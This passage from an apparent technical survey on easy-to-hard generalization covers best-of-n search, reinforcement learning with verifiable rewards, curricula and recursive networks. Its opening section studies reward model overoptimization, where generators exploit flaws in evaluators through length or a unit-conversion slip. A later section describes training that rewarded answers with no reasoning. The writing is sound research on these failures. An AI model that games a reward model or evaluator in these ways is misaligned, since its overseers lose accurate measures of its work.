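Suppose an evaluator mistakenly gives one in 1,000 wrong solutions a near-perfect score, and best-of-*n* search draws 1,024 solutions to each problem. On an easy problem where the generator is right 80% of the time, about 205 solutions are wrong, and there is a 19% chance that at least one of them gets a near-perfect score. On a hard problem where the generator is right 1% of the time, about 1,014 are wrong, the chance rises to 64%, and only about ten solutions are correct. So best-of-*n* is riskier on hard problems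 even if the evaluator is equally accurate on both kinds, and the benchmarks above suggest that the evaluator is less accurate on hard ones.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect without paying for human judgments. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the source of truth, had it label up to 100,000 comparisons, and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimized generators against the smaller models and watched the true score. It rose at first and later fell. For best-of-*n*, the gain in the true score followed

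$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}}$$

where *d* measures how far the selected solutions have moved from what the generator normally writes. The constant α sets how fast the true score rises at first, and β how quickly errors in the reward model take over. For reinforcement learning, the formula has log *d* in place of the second *d*. Larger reward models and more training data led to less overoptimization, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance.

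The formula shows how a sample count chosen on easy problems could be too high for hard ones. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25 on easy problems, the gain peaks at 1, with about 150 samples. If β is 0.5 on hard problems and α is unchanged, the gain peaks at 0.5, with about six samples, and drawing 150 samples gives no gain. Gao and colleagues did not separate their prompts by difficulty, so whether β rises this way is a guess, though using a reward model outside its training range could plausibly raise it.

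Gao and colleagues distinguish several ways in which optimization goes wrong, and two matter most here. The first is noise. If a score is the true quality plus independent random error, selecting for high scores partly selects for lucky errors. When the error varies as much as the quality does, only half of each gain in score is real, but the true quality still goes up. The second is that optimization produces solutions unlike any in the reward model's training data. Suppose longer answers were always better in training, so the reward model scores them higher. The generator will keep adding length even after it stops helping. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the eventual fall in the true score to this kind of failure. Hard problems need longer and less familiar solutions, so a reward model trained on easy problems is already judging solutions somewhat unlike its training data before optimization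 starts.

The 2024 study may contain a small example of overoptimization. One question asks for the surface area, in square inches, of a cube with a volume of one cubic foot. The correct answer is 864, because each side is 12 inches. Before reinforcement learning, the 7-billion-parameter model trained on PRM800K answered 6. Afterward it wrote in a very different style, with short lines that mostly began with "So", and still answered 6. Every line of the new solution is true for a side of 1 foot, but the solution never converts feet to inches. An evaluator that scores lines one at a time could easily give all of them high marks. Sun and colleagues suspect that overoptimization also explains why weighted voting beat best-of-*n* in their experiments, when earlier studies had found little difference.

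Changing the training algorithm doesn't remove the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods such as DPO, which train on preference data without a separate reward model. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length.

How much optimization an evaluator can support depends on its training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, had a 70-billion-parameter reward model supply the labels and trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons. The achievable gain grew roughly as

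$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is how far training may move the generator from its starting point. (*K* is the square of the *d* above.) Past a *K* of about log *M*, more optimization brings no further gain and risks a loss. The logarithm makes extra data a slow remedy: going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises the ceiling by about 12%.

The full theory multiplies *M* by *p*, the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given question. Aouad and colleagues describe *p* as a rough measure of how well comparisons carry over between questions, so easy comparisons that provide little information about hard questions would act like a small *p*. With 100,000 comparisons, lowering *p* from 10% to 1% reduces the amount of optimization the data can support by about a quarter. This figure illustrates the direction of the effect more than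 its size, because the model is stylized, with independent, normally distributed rewards, and the experiments did not test a change in difficulty.

The standard remedy is to collect fresh labels on the generator's new outputs and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same amount of optimization into several rounds of relabeling and retraining raises the final true score. In easy-to-hard training, people can supply fresh labels only for easy problems, so any tricks the generator learns on hard problems stay uncorrected.

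In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) train a language model to reason before it judges, using problems whose answers a program can check, and then use its comparisons to reward a generator. They argue that a reward model that outputs only a number is easier to exploit. Their method worked better than ordinary reward models and rule-based checking on mathematics and physics, including answers that are hard to verify, and on instruction-following tasks that have no checkable answer. Evaluators trained on outputs from the generator they would judge did better than evaluators trained on other models' outputs, and better than a larger model that was only prompted.

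When correct answers are available, overoptimization is easy to recognize because the evaluator's score keeps rising while accuracy falls. On hard problems without answers, the fall in accuracy can't be measured, but there may be other signs. The highest-scoring solution may disagree more and more often with the weighted vote, or the generator's style may drift away from the solutions the evaluator trained on. The most informative check is to hold out the hardest problems that people can still label and measure accuracy on them. If accuracy peaks at 50 samples on those problems and at 200 on easier ones, the best number for still harder problems is probably below 50.

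## Reinforcement learning on easier problems and the order of training

An answer key is harder to exploit than a reward model. A developer who distrusts a reward model's scores on hard problems can restrict reinforcement learning to easier problems with known answers and rely on the improvement carrying over to the hard ones. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model against an automatic check, such as an answer key or a set of code tests.

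### How difficulty changes the signal

Most of the studies below use an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each problem, the model writes a group of solutions, often eight. A program gives solution *i* a reward *r*ᵢ of 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO then scores each solution against the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

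The update raises the probability of solutions with a positive score and lowers the probability of those with a negative score. If a share *p* of the group is correct, each correct solution scores √((1 − *p*)/*p*) and each wrong one scores −√(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

| Correct out of 8 | Solve rate | Score of each correct solution | Score of each wrong solution | Combined size of all eight scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
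| 0 | 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 5.3 |
| 4 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 | 8 |
| 7 | 0.875 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 5.3 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | none | 0 |

At a solve rate of 0 or 1, every solution earns exactly the average reward, so training doesn't favor any solution over another. (The formula gives zero divided by zero, so implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator.) *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) checked this on 190 problems that a small mathematics model had either always or never solved in 512 attempts. The reward signal vanished, and only the penalty for drifting from the original model still affected training.

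Very hard problems usually have the same effect on training as impossible ones. If a model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, a group of eight attempts contains a correct solution only about 8% of the time. When a correct solution appears, it gets a score of 2.65 even if the model reached the answer by luck.

### Easy training, harder tests

Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one that ran the MATH experiments, wrote 40 problem generators with adjustable complexity for *OMEGA*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 problems from levels 1 and 2, then tested it on those and higher levels. Training generally helped at level 3, but the gains flattened at higher levels. The gains also varied by subject. On logic puzzles, the model started at 30% and gained 61 points at the trained levels and 53 points on harder puzzles. On geometry, it started below 15% and gained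 31 points at the trained levels and 8 points on harder problems.

Problems about greatest common divisors show the limit most clearly. Training on levels 1 and 2 raised accuracy at level 3 from 6% to 10% but left level 5 at 3%, and adding levels 3 and 4 to the training data did not change the level 5 result. If the test had 100 problems per level, as in the team's tests of commercial models, the gain at level 3 is four problems and could be chance. The result at level 5 is more informative because correct labels from just one level below did not help.

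*Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (Mordig, Opedal and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results on generated arithmetic word problems and logic puzzles of controlled difficulty. One type of word problem is a chain of steps, each using the result of the previous one, and another requires combining many quantities in a single step. The table shows accuracy on problems harder than any in training. Its last two columns compare training on the easier levels in random order with training on them from easiest to hardest.

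| Training problems | Test problems | Model | Untrained | Random order | Easy-to-hard order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chains of 1–5 steps | 6 steps | Llama 3.2 1B | 16% | 87% | 86% |
| Chains of 1–5 steps | 10 steps | Llama 3.2 1B | 5% | 60% | 63% |
| Chains of 1–5 steps | 11–18 steps | Llama 3.2 1B | 3% | 27% | 28% |
| Chains of 1–5 steps | 11–18 steps | Llama 3.2 3B | 44% | 87% | 87% |
| Combining 2–10 quantities | 11 quantities | Llama 3.2 1B | 2% | 93% | 88% |
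| Combining 2–10 quantities | 16–19 quantities | Llama 3.2 1B | 0% | 53% | 52% |

Accuracy still falls as test problems get further from the training problems, but one model went from solving none of the longest combining problems to solving half of them without training on any that long. Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions to the same easier problems sometimes made models worse than they were without training. Mordig and colleagues attribute this to the models memorizing the structure of the training examples.

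*Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (2025) offers one explanation for such differences. In its experiments on probability questions, reinforcement learning improved performance on more complex queries only if the model already had a basic rate of success. That fits the 1-billion-parameter model's results on combining problems, since the model solved 59% of the shortest problems before training. OMEGA's results fit less well, because Sun and colleagues found no consistent relation between starting accuracy and improvement.

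The kind of difficulty probably matters as well. A longer word problem repeats operations the model has already practiced. In another OMEGA test, the model practiced two skills separately, such as finding the greatest common divisor of two integers and finding the roots of a polynomial. It then tried problems that need both, such as finding the greatest common divisor of two polynomials. It improved a lot on the separate skills but almost always failed to combine them. On problems where the practiced method becomes unworkable and a new idea is needed, accuracy mostly stayed near zero. In one such setting, involving the rank of a matrix, the untrained model had done unusually well and training made the model worse. Unsolved research problems are more likely to need a new combination or idea than extra steps of familiar arithmetic.

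### Training problems that are too easy

Training can raise a model's average accuracy while reducing the range of problems it can solve at all. Researchers measure that range with pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. For a problem with solve rate *p*, it equals

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a model solves problem A on 50% of attempts and problem B on 10%. After training, it solves A on 90% of attempts and never solves B. Averaged over the two problems, its accuracy on one attempt has risen from 30% to 45%, but its pass@32 has fallen from 98% to 50%.

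*QuestA* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a decline of this kind. Nemotron-1.5B, a small mathematical reasoning model, attempted each problem eight times. The problems it solved seven or eight times formed an easy set, and those it solved at most once formed a hard set, with about 4,000 problems in each. After 1,000 steps of GRPO, the model trained on the easy set had a lower pass@*k* than the untrained model, and the gap widened as *k* grew. The model trained on the hard set had a higher pass@*k*, but it learned much more slowly because it rarely earned a reward.

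Results on chart reading are similar. *Chart-RL* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that accepts images, on either 6,200 easy charts or 448 hard ones. A typical easy question asks for the sodium content of one sample, while a typical hard one asks for the accuracy of the model with the second-highest running time, which takes several steps to find.

| Training | MultiChartQA | ChartInsights |
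|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 36.4% |
| 6,200 easy charts | 34.8% | 36.0% |
| 448 hard charts | 41.1% | 40.6% |
| 10 hard charts | 39.1% | 39.1% |

The easy-trained model quickly earned about 90% of the available reward and then stopped improving. Its lower benchmark scores are weak evidence of harm, because a 0.4-point drop on MultiChartQA's 2,000 questions is well within chance. The lack of any gain from 6,200 examples is more informative. Difficulty may not be the only cause, because the easy and hard charts came from different datasets.

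Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) reproduced the narrowing in a system small enough to control completely in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*. They pretrained an image classifier on handwritten digits, with some digits far more common than others, and then trained it with GRPO. Common digits stood in for easy problems and rare ones for hard problems. Training on the common digits reduced pass@*k*. Training on the rare digits raised pass@*k* at first, but it fell as the network forgot the common ones. A network with no pretraining showed no such decline.

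Nguyen and colleagues argue that a pretrained network stays so close to its starting point during reinforcement learning that a linear approximation describes its changes well. It can therefore refine the features it already has, but it is slow to learn anything they don't capture. They found signs that language models also stay close to their starting points. In those models, mixed training mostly improved performance on easier problems, while training on hard problems did more to widen the range of problems the model could solve.

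These studies define "easy" by the model's own solve rate or by the kind of question, whereas the easy-to-hard proposal needs problems that are easy for people to label. The two definitions differ as long as the model still fails on some problems that people can label reliably. Sun and colleagues ensured this in OMEGA by choosing training levels on which the untrained model scored below 50%. As models improve, they fail on fewer of the problems that people can label reliably, and reinforcement learning on problems a model already solves gives almost no signal.

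### What a single training problem reinforces

The sample-difficulty study trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on one problem at a time to isolate each problem's effect. It classed a problem as easy if the model solved it in all eight initial attempts, hard if every attempt failed, and medium otherwise. The table shows accuracy on 500 contest problems after training, with ten training runs per group. Before this training, the model scored 64.0%.

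| Training problem | Average | Worst run | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 66.3% | 65.0% | 68.6% |
| Medium | 67.3% | 64.6% | 72.0% |
| Hard | 63.5% | 48.0% | 71.4% |

The model's solve rates at the start of training overlapped between the easy problems (70% to 88%) and the medium ones (59% to 81%), so the one-point difference between the two groups' averages means little. In three of the hard runs, the model never earned a reward, and its accuracy stayed within about a point of where it started, as the formula predicts. In most of the other hard runs, it went from almost never solving its training problem to almost always solving it, and the effect on other problems ranged from a clear gain to a severe loss.

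In one harmful run, the model gave only the final answer, 40, to a geometry problem, with no reasoning. The answer was correct, so the program rewarded it, and training made answers without reasoning more likely. Over 58 training steps, the average response shrank from 511 tokens (word fragments) to 46, and accuracy on the 500 contest problems fell from 65% to 48%. Most of the shortening came in the first 20 steps, before accuracy fell.

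To see what changed inside the model, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's activations into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognizable kind of text. They tracked which features became more or less active on words associated with reasoning.

Easy problems mainly strengthened features for direct calculation and short answers, and weakened those for longer deliberation. Medium problems strengthened features for calculation and for multi-step reasoning, such as those for words that introduce a conclusion or check a proof. Hard problems strengthened many features, including some for filler words and the letters naming points in geometry, but weakened more reasoning features than the other groups did. Hard problems that improved the model tended to strengthen reasoning features, while harmful ones tended to weaken them. The evidence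 is mostly correlational. The autoencoder also learned its features from a model trained on all the data, so it may have missed features specific to one group.

When trained on a whole difficulty group, the 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 33.6% over five benchmarks with the easy group, 38.1% with the medium group and 31.9% with the hard group, compared with 30.9% untrained. Training on the full set gave 37.6% in one of the study's tables and 36.7% in another, so the medium group's lead over the full set is uncertain.

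No matter which single problem it was trained on, the model solved none of the hard test problems, which is the result most relevant to easy-to-hard generalization. One problem is very little training data, but larger gains on easy and medium test problems can hide a complete lack of progress on hard ones.

### Does the order of training matter?

Curriculum learning, which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues introduced in 2009, takes its inspiration from the way people learn through structured instruction. Unlike easy-only training, a curriculum eventually reaches the hard problems and uses their answers. Its appeal for reinforcement learning is that practice on easy problems might raise the solve rate on harder ones above zero, so that they start to produce a signal. (Some proofs show that a curriculum can be necessary, and a later section covers them.)

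Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) report the clearest success in *Reasoning Gym*, a library of more than 100 programs that generate problems and check the answers. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to spell words backward. The curriculum started with three-letter words and lengthened them whenever performance over 20 training steps exceeded 70%. The comparison run drew words of every length from the start. The curriculum-trained model learned faster and performed better at the end, even on the longest words. But this is one simple task, and training made only one pass through the data, which favors whichever method learns faster.

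Mordig and colleagues tested a wider range of models and schedules and found no consistent benefit. They compared easy-to-hard, hard-to-easy and mixed schedules with random order, giving each the same number of updates. Random order did about as well (see the last two columns of their results above), even where the untrained model solved almost none of the harder training problems. The 1-billion-parameter model started at 4% on problems with ten quantities and reached 94% with either order.

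Random order may work because GRPO creates its own curriculum. Problems the model never solves barely affect the updates until practice on easier ones makes them solvable. A deliberate curriculum would then mostly save the computation spent on failed attempts, and could look better in a short run without reaching a higher final score. Mordig and colleagues also suggest that ordering might affect the speed of learning more than the final result, but they did not test this.

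*Understanding Curriculum Learning in Large Language Models via Cross-Difficulty Optimization Dynamics* (2026) compared three training schedules on three tasks, and each schedule performed best on one task.

| Task | Measure of difficulty | Curriculum | Mixed | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | Blank cells | 20.5% | 19.0% | 16.4% |
| Math word problems | Reasoning steps | 35.0% | 39.0% | 35.3% |
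| Programming | GPT's success rate | 58.0% | 58.2% | 60.7% |

*What Makes a Good Curriculum?* (2025) also found that whether easy-to-hard or hard-to-easy order works better depends on the model, the task and the measure of difficulty.

### Following the model's own solve rate

A fixed order doesn't adjust to what the model learns during training. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead kept only problems the current model solved 20% to 80% of the time. The average solve rate stayed near 50%, where the training signal is strongest, and the method beat ordinary GRPO. Filtering in advance with another model's solve rates brought only marginal gains, because problems that are hard for one model may not be hard for another.

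The best difficulty to train toward may be slightly above medium. *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (2026) started with medium problems and moved to moderately harder ones, which improved results across three random seeds. Moving to even harder problems consistently made results worse.

Hints can raise the solve rate on problems a model almost never solves. Li and colleagues took problems with a solve rate near zero and gave the model the first half of a written solution, then later only the first quarter. Suppose the model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of writing each half of a solution correctly, and so a one-in-a-million chance of writing the whole. Training then needs about a million attempts to find a success without the half-solution hint, and about a thousand with it. Tested without hints on five benchmarks, the Nemotron model averaged 53.1% before this training, 60.3% after training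 with half-solution hints throughout, and 63.3% after training with hints that shrank.

In the SPARKLE experiments, reported in *Beyond Accuracy*, Wang, Ming and colleagues (2025) compared giving hints with other ways of training on hard problems. They first trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 40,000 varied mathematics problems. They then identified 6,500 problems that it failed in all 20 attempts and continued training in three ways: on a mixture of easy and hard problems, on hard problems alone, or on hard problems with anywhere from none to all of a worked solution given as a hint.

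| Training | Average of five tests | AIME 2024 | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 65.0% | 46.7% | 80.0% | 91.8% |
| Then mixed | 63.1% | 40.0% | 80.8% | 92.5% |
| Then hard only | 63.6% | 41.7% | 80.5% | 92.5% |
| Then hard with hints | 67.0% | 50.4% | 81.0% | 92.4% |

Only the version with hints improved the average. Most of the difference comes from small contests such as AIME 2024, where the 3.7-point gain is about one of 30 questions. On the larger tests, the three versions score nearly the same. The comparison also provides little evidence about training order, because all three versions came after the same first stage.

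A curriculum that keeps moving toward a model's failures will collect problems with wrong answer keys, so any method that trains on failures must prepare its hard set carefully. An AI system and then people screened the 6,500 failed problems, leaving 5,700. The people removed problems with flawed solutions.

Rewriting hard problems as simpler variants can also raise the solve rate. In *Cog-DRIFT* (2026), up to 18.9% of the hard problems became solvable during training, compared with 1% to 4% for earlier methods.

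### When the hard answers are unknown

Nearly all of these successes depend on checking the model's answers at every level of difficulty, which the easy-to-hard proposal assumes is impossible.

| Method | What it needs for the hard problems |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on easy problems only | Nothing |
| Backward-spelling curriculum | A program that computes the answer at any length |
| Filtering by solve rate | Correct answers, to measure the solve rate |
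| Hints | Correct answers and worked solutions |
| Simpler variants of hard problems | Answers that a program can check |

Liang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SwS*, came closest to doing without human labels. They found the topics on which a model kept failing, had a language model write new problems on them, and took the answers from a stronger reasoning model. They kept a problem only if at least half of the stronger model's attempts agreed on the answer and the model in training solved it between 25% and 75% of the time. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 56.7% over eight benchmarks, compared with 46.7% after the same amount of extra training on the original problems.

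This doesn't solve the problem for the most capable models, which have no stronger model to learn from. The most common answer can also be wrong, as it was on the robot problem in the previous section. A mistake that most attempts share would pass the filter, and training would then reinforce it.

A more promising use of automatic checking is to train on tasks whose answers a program can compute at any difficulty, and rely on transfer to other subjects. Stojanovski and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model only on algorithmic tasks, and its accuracy rose from 24% to 53% on their algebra problems and from 1% to 23% on geometry. Training on generated mathematics problems raised the model's score on MATH from 48.5% to 58.2%, but its score on GSM8K by only half a point. Part of the larger gain may come from learning how to lay out an answer, because the GSM8K prompt included eight solved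 examples and the MATH prompt had none. A second model gained only 1.1 points on MATH.

Within a subject, the best available training set is probably the hardest problems that people can still label reliably, excluding those the model always solves. Developers need reliable labels to measure how often the model solves a problem, so a curriculum has to stop at the hardest problems that have them.

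Deciding how long to train is harder. Nguyen and colleagues found that training on hard problems widened the range of problems a model could solve at first, then narrowed it, and a developer without hard labels can't see that turning point directly. The developer can monitor response length without labels, and in the run where the model learned to give bare answers, response length collapsed before accuracy did. Held-out problems near the limit of what people can label give a more direct warning, if the developer tracks pass@*k* on them as well as average accuracy.

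## Solving larger instances by running the same computation longer

Some of the word problems in the previous section were harder only because they were longer, and a model trained on short chains could often solve longer ones. Researchers study this kind of difficulty in puzzles such as mazes, where a hard problem is a larger version of an easy one and a known procedure solves every size. A neural network isn't needed to solve these puzzles, but they are useful for experiments because a program can compute reliable answers even for test problems far harder than the training problems.

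### Running parity

In the running-parity task, which papers call prefix sums modulo two, the input is a string of zeros and ones. Each output bit is 1 if the number of ones so far is odd, and 0 if it is even.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Output | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each output bit is the same as the previous one if the new input bit is 0, and the opposite if the new input bit is 1. Applying this rule one bit at a time takes 512 steps for a 512-bit string. Flipping any input bit flips every output bit from that position on, so the last output depends on the entire string. Combining neighboring bits in parallel, then pairs, then groups of four, is faster, but longer strings still need more rounds. A 32-bit string takes 5 rounds and a 512-bit string takes 9.

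A feed-forward network passes its input through a fixed series of layers, each with its own parameters, so it can't add steps for a longer input. A recurrent network reuses one block of layers, so it can run that block more times after training.

Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, compared the two designs. They trained networks on 10,000 strings of 32 bits and tested them on longer strings. They also trained on 9×9 mazes and tested on 13×13 ones, and trained on chess puzzles rated below 1,385 and tested on higher-rated ones. An answer counted as correct only if every part was right.

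At the same depth, recurrent networks did somewhat better than feed-forward networks. With 48 layers, they solved 35% of 40-bit strings, compared with 23%. Extra iterations made a much bigger difference, raising accuracy on the longer strings above 90%. Feed-forward networks with 132, 264 and 528 layers solved at most 53% of 40-bit strings and 27% of 44-bit strings. On mazes, recurrent networks trained with 20 iterations solved about half of the larger mazes, and more than 70% with five extra iterations. The gains on chess were modest.

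The recurrent networks settled the early bits of a string first and then worked toward the end, much like the rule above. Schwarzschild and colleagues used the answer from the iteration in which the network was most confident, a selection method that requires no labels.

### Overthinking

Recurrent networks can also reach a correct answer and then change it to a wrong one. In one of the 2021 maze examples, the output was right for two iterations before a few pixels flipped. Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022) call this overthinking in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*. The earlier networks solved none of the paper's 512-bit strings, and Bansal and colleagues made two changes to fix this.

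The first is recall, which feeds the problem back in at every step. In the original design, the network's internal state φ depends on the input *x* only through the starting state, so if the state becomes distorted over hundreds of iterations, the problem itself is lost. With recall, the repeated block *r* receives both:

$$\phi_{t+1} = r([\phi_t, x])$$

The other change is a progressive loss. During training, the network runs for a random number of iterations, and the resulting state becomes a new starting point. Training then adjusts the parameters so that a random number of further iterations leads to the correct solution. Because the network can't depend on which iteration it is on, it has to learn a step that makes progress from whatever state it is in.

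Networks with both changes, trained on 32-bit strings with at most 30 iterations, solved 97% of 512-bit strings after about 200 iterations. Networks with recall alone reached the same accuracy but took about twice as many iterations. On 59×59 mazes, networks without recall failed, networks with recall alone solved 83%, and networks with both changes solved 97%. The best networks also solved 74 of 100 mazes of size 201×201, using 2,000 iterations. Of the 26 failures, 20 had a single wrong pixel.

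Bansal and colleagues then altered the networks' internal states. When they erased the state after a network had solved a maze, it solved the maze again from the input. When they replaced the state with one from a different maze, the network still solved the maze in its input. Such a network approaches a fixed point, a state that further iterations barely change.

Some of these results depended on information that would be unavailable in real use. Bansal and colleagues justified the network's width and its training limit of 30 iterations with accuracy on 512-bit strings. In chess, they gained about 4 percentage points on test puzzles that were the next 100,000 in difficulty after the training puzzles.

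### Recursive models since 2025

Interest in repeated computation grew again with *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025), which describes a 27-million-parameter network that repeatedly updates its internal state using a fast module and a slow one. Trained on about 1,000 examples without pretraining, the network scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI, a set of colored-grid puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples. OpenAI's o3-mini-high scored 34.5%.

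*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) replaced the hierarchical model's two modules with a single two-layer network, the Tiny Recursive Model. Accuracy on a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles rose from 55.0% to 87.4%. Most of that gain disappeared when the training signal passed through only the last step of the recursion. The paper also cites an independent analysis that attributes most of the hierarchical model's success on ARC-AGI to deep supervision. Deep supervision scores the model's answer after each of up to 16 rounds and starts each new round from the state reached in the previous one. Like the progressive loss, it trains the model to improve a partial solution.

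These models are weak evidence for easy-to-hard generalization, because their Sudoku training puzzles were as hard as the test puzzles. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, found that the hierarchical model didn't reliably generalize from hard puzzles to easy ones either. It sometimes failed on a Sudoku with one blank cell, and it kept a correct solution in only about 75% of very simple puzzles. Adding a partly solved copy of each training puzzle removed these failures and raised accuracy on the hard puzzles from 55.0% to 59.9%. On a typical hard puzzle, the model's error stayed flat for many rounds and then suddenly dropped to zero, or never reached zero. Ren and Liu therefore describe the model as guessing repeatedly rather than refining an answer.

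*What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled comparison of recursive models outside their training range. The models were given arithmetic expressions with the operators hidden, such as 3 ? 4 ? 5 = 35, where the answer is (3 + 4) × 5. They trained on expressions with results up to 101 and were tested on results from 102 to 201. The paper's own model solved 71% of the test problems, compared with 36% for the Tiny Recursive Model.

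Two versions of their model differed only in which of the recent iterations the training signal passed through. One scored 99.6% on results in the familiar range and 17.9% outside it, while the other scored 96.3% and 71.2%. These are single runs, but the gap outside the familiar range is large, and a developer who chose by accuracy on familiar problems would have picked the version that did worse outside that range. Running the model for more rounds than in training helped most on arithmetic and Sudoku and did little for mazes or ARC-AGI.

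Large models have since overtaken recursive models on ARC-AGI. *Generative Recursive Reasoning* (2026) lists Gemini 3 Pro at 75.0% on the first version of the benchmark, while Shakhvalieva and colleagues' model reached 59.5%. But all the large reasoning models in the same comparison scored 0% on the very hard Sudoku set.

### DART and the growing number of wrong answers

*DART* attributes part of the difficulty to how training treats wrong answers. A Sudoku with 16 blank cells has 9¹⁶, or about 2 × 10¹⁵, ways to fill them, and one with 40 blanks has about 10³⁸, but the number of correct solutions grows little, if at all. Ordinary training compares the model's output with one exact solution, which gives little guidance about which of the many wrong answers are nearly right.

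The method softens the training target by adding small random noise to the correct solution. The target becomes a set of probabilities close to that solution, and the correct choice in each cell remains the most probable. The method also trains a critic, a second network that takes the problem and a proposed solution as input and learns to score the softened targets above the model's outputs. The model then trains to match the correct solution and to raise the critic's score.

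All the networks in the table use recall and were trained on 9×9 mazes or on the 500,000 easiest chess puzzles. Label smoothing is a simpler technique that moves a little of the target's probability from the correct choice to all the others equally.

| Training | 31×31 mazes, final | Chess, best iteration | Chess, iteration 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.9% | 80.8% | 0.9% |
| Progressive loss | 75.0% | 83.5% | 83.5% |
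| Label smoothing | 98.2% | 79.3% | 0.1% |
| DART | 99.9% | 84.8% | 11.1% |
| DART with progressive loss | 98.7% | 83.6% | 83.5% |

The method nearly solved the mazes, but label smoothing came close with much less computation. The ordinary figure averages one run that nearly solved the task and another that stalled at about 48%. The progressive-loss networks did far worse here than in the 2022 study, which reported 97% on larger mazes, so the baseline may be weak. On chess, the progressive loss prevented the late collapse, but DART alone did not.

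The number of possible wrong answers can't be the whole explanation. Bansal and colleagues' networks usually found the right output among the 2⁵¹² possibilities for a 512-bit string, because a network that has learned the rule doesn't have to choose among them. In Sudoku and chess, by contrast, the solver may have to try a possibility and abandon it. A Tiny Recursive Model trained on puzzles with 20% of the cells hidden solved 32.3% of puzzles with 50% hidden. Doubling its depth raised that to only 32.6%, and DART raised it to about 38%. *DART* acknowledges that these models have no explicit way to verify a guess or backtrack.

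### Transformers on longer problems

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, apply a fixed number of layers for each token they write. They often fail when a problem needs more dependent steps than the training problems did. On tasks where the answer is a remainder, *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) reports chance-level accuracy at twice the longest training length for a model trained only on final answers. This held even when the remainder was just odd or even. (A later section covers the theory of which procedures transformers can learn.)

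Writing out the reasoning adds computation because each new token takes another pass through the network. The earlier tokens also store intermediate results. On the parity task, a model that writes each running total needs only the last total and the next input bit to continue. The model still has to find the right place in a longer input, so written steps help but don't guarantee success.

Looping a model's layers adds computation without writing out intermediate steps. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) reuses one block of layers for an adjustable number of steps and adds the input back each time, as recall does. Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues found in *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) that extra loops let such models combine more facts than they had in training, but that too many loops caused overthinking again.

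Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, examined why looped transformers eventually fail. One task gives a starting entity and a list of relations to follow, one after another. If each step goes wrong with probability *h*, given that all earlier steps were right, and the model rarely recovers from a mistake, the chance of completing *K* steps correctly is

$$S_K = (1-h)^K$$

If a model had a 2% chance of error per step, it would complete 10 steps correctly 82% of the time but 100 steps 13% of the time. The real models did worse than a constant error rate implies, because their internal states also degraded on longer inputs. In a model trained on inputs of up to 12 tokens, accuracy on later steps of a 30-token input was 5.5%. Replacing the model's running state with the state from a 20-token version of the same problem raised accuracy to 83.6%.

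A correct final answer didn't always mean that the model had followed every step. One task repeatedly multiplies a number by the next input, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by 50. When the next input is 10, the result depends only on the earlier number's remainder after division by 5, so a model can get the final answer right without tracking the full chain. The models generalized to longer inputs more often on tasks that allowed such shortcuts.

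### Labeling slightly harder problems with the model itself

A model that can solve problems slightly harder than its training set can label them and use the answers as new training data. Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, turned this into a loop:

1. Train a small transformer on correct answers to easy problems.
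2. Have it answer new problems that are one notch harder.
3. Discard answers that look unreliable.
4. Train on the old and new data together, and repeat.

The simplest test was addition with the digits written in reverse order, so that the model adds the ones first. The model started with correct answers for numbers of up to 16 digits and reached near-perfect accuracy at 100 digits without filtering, as the numbers grew by one digit per round.

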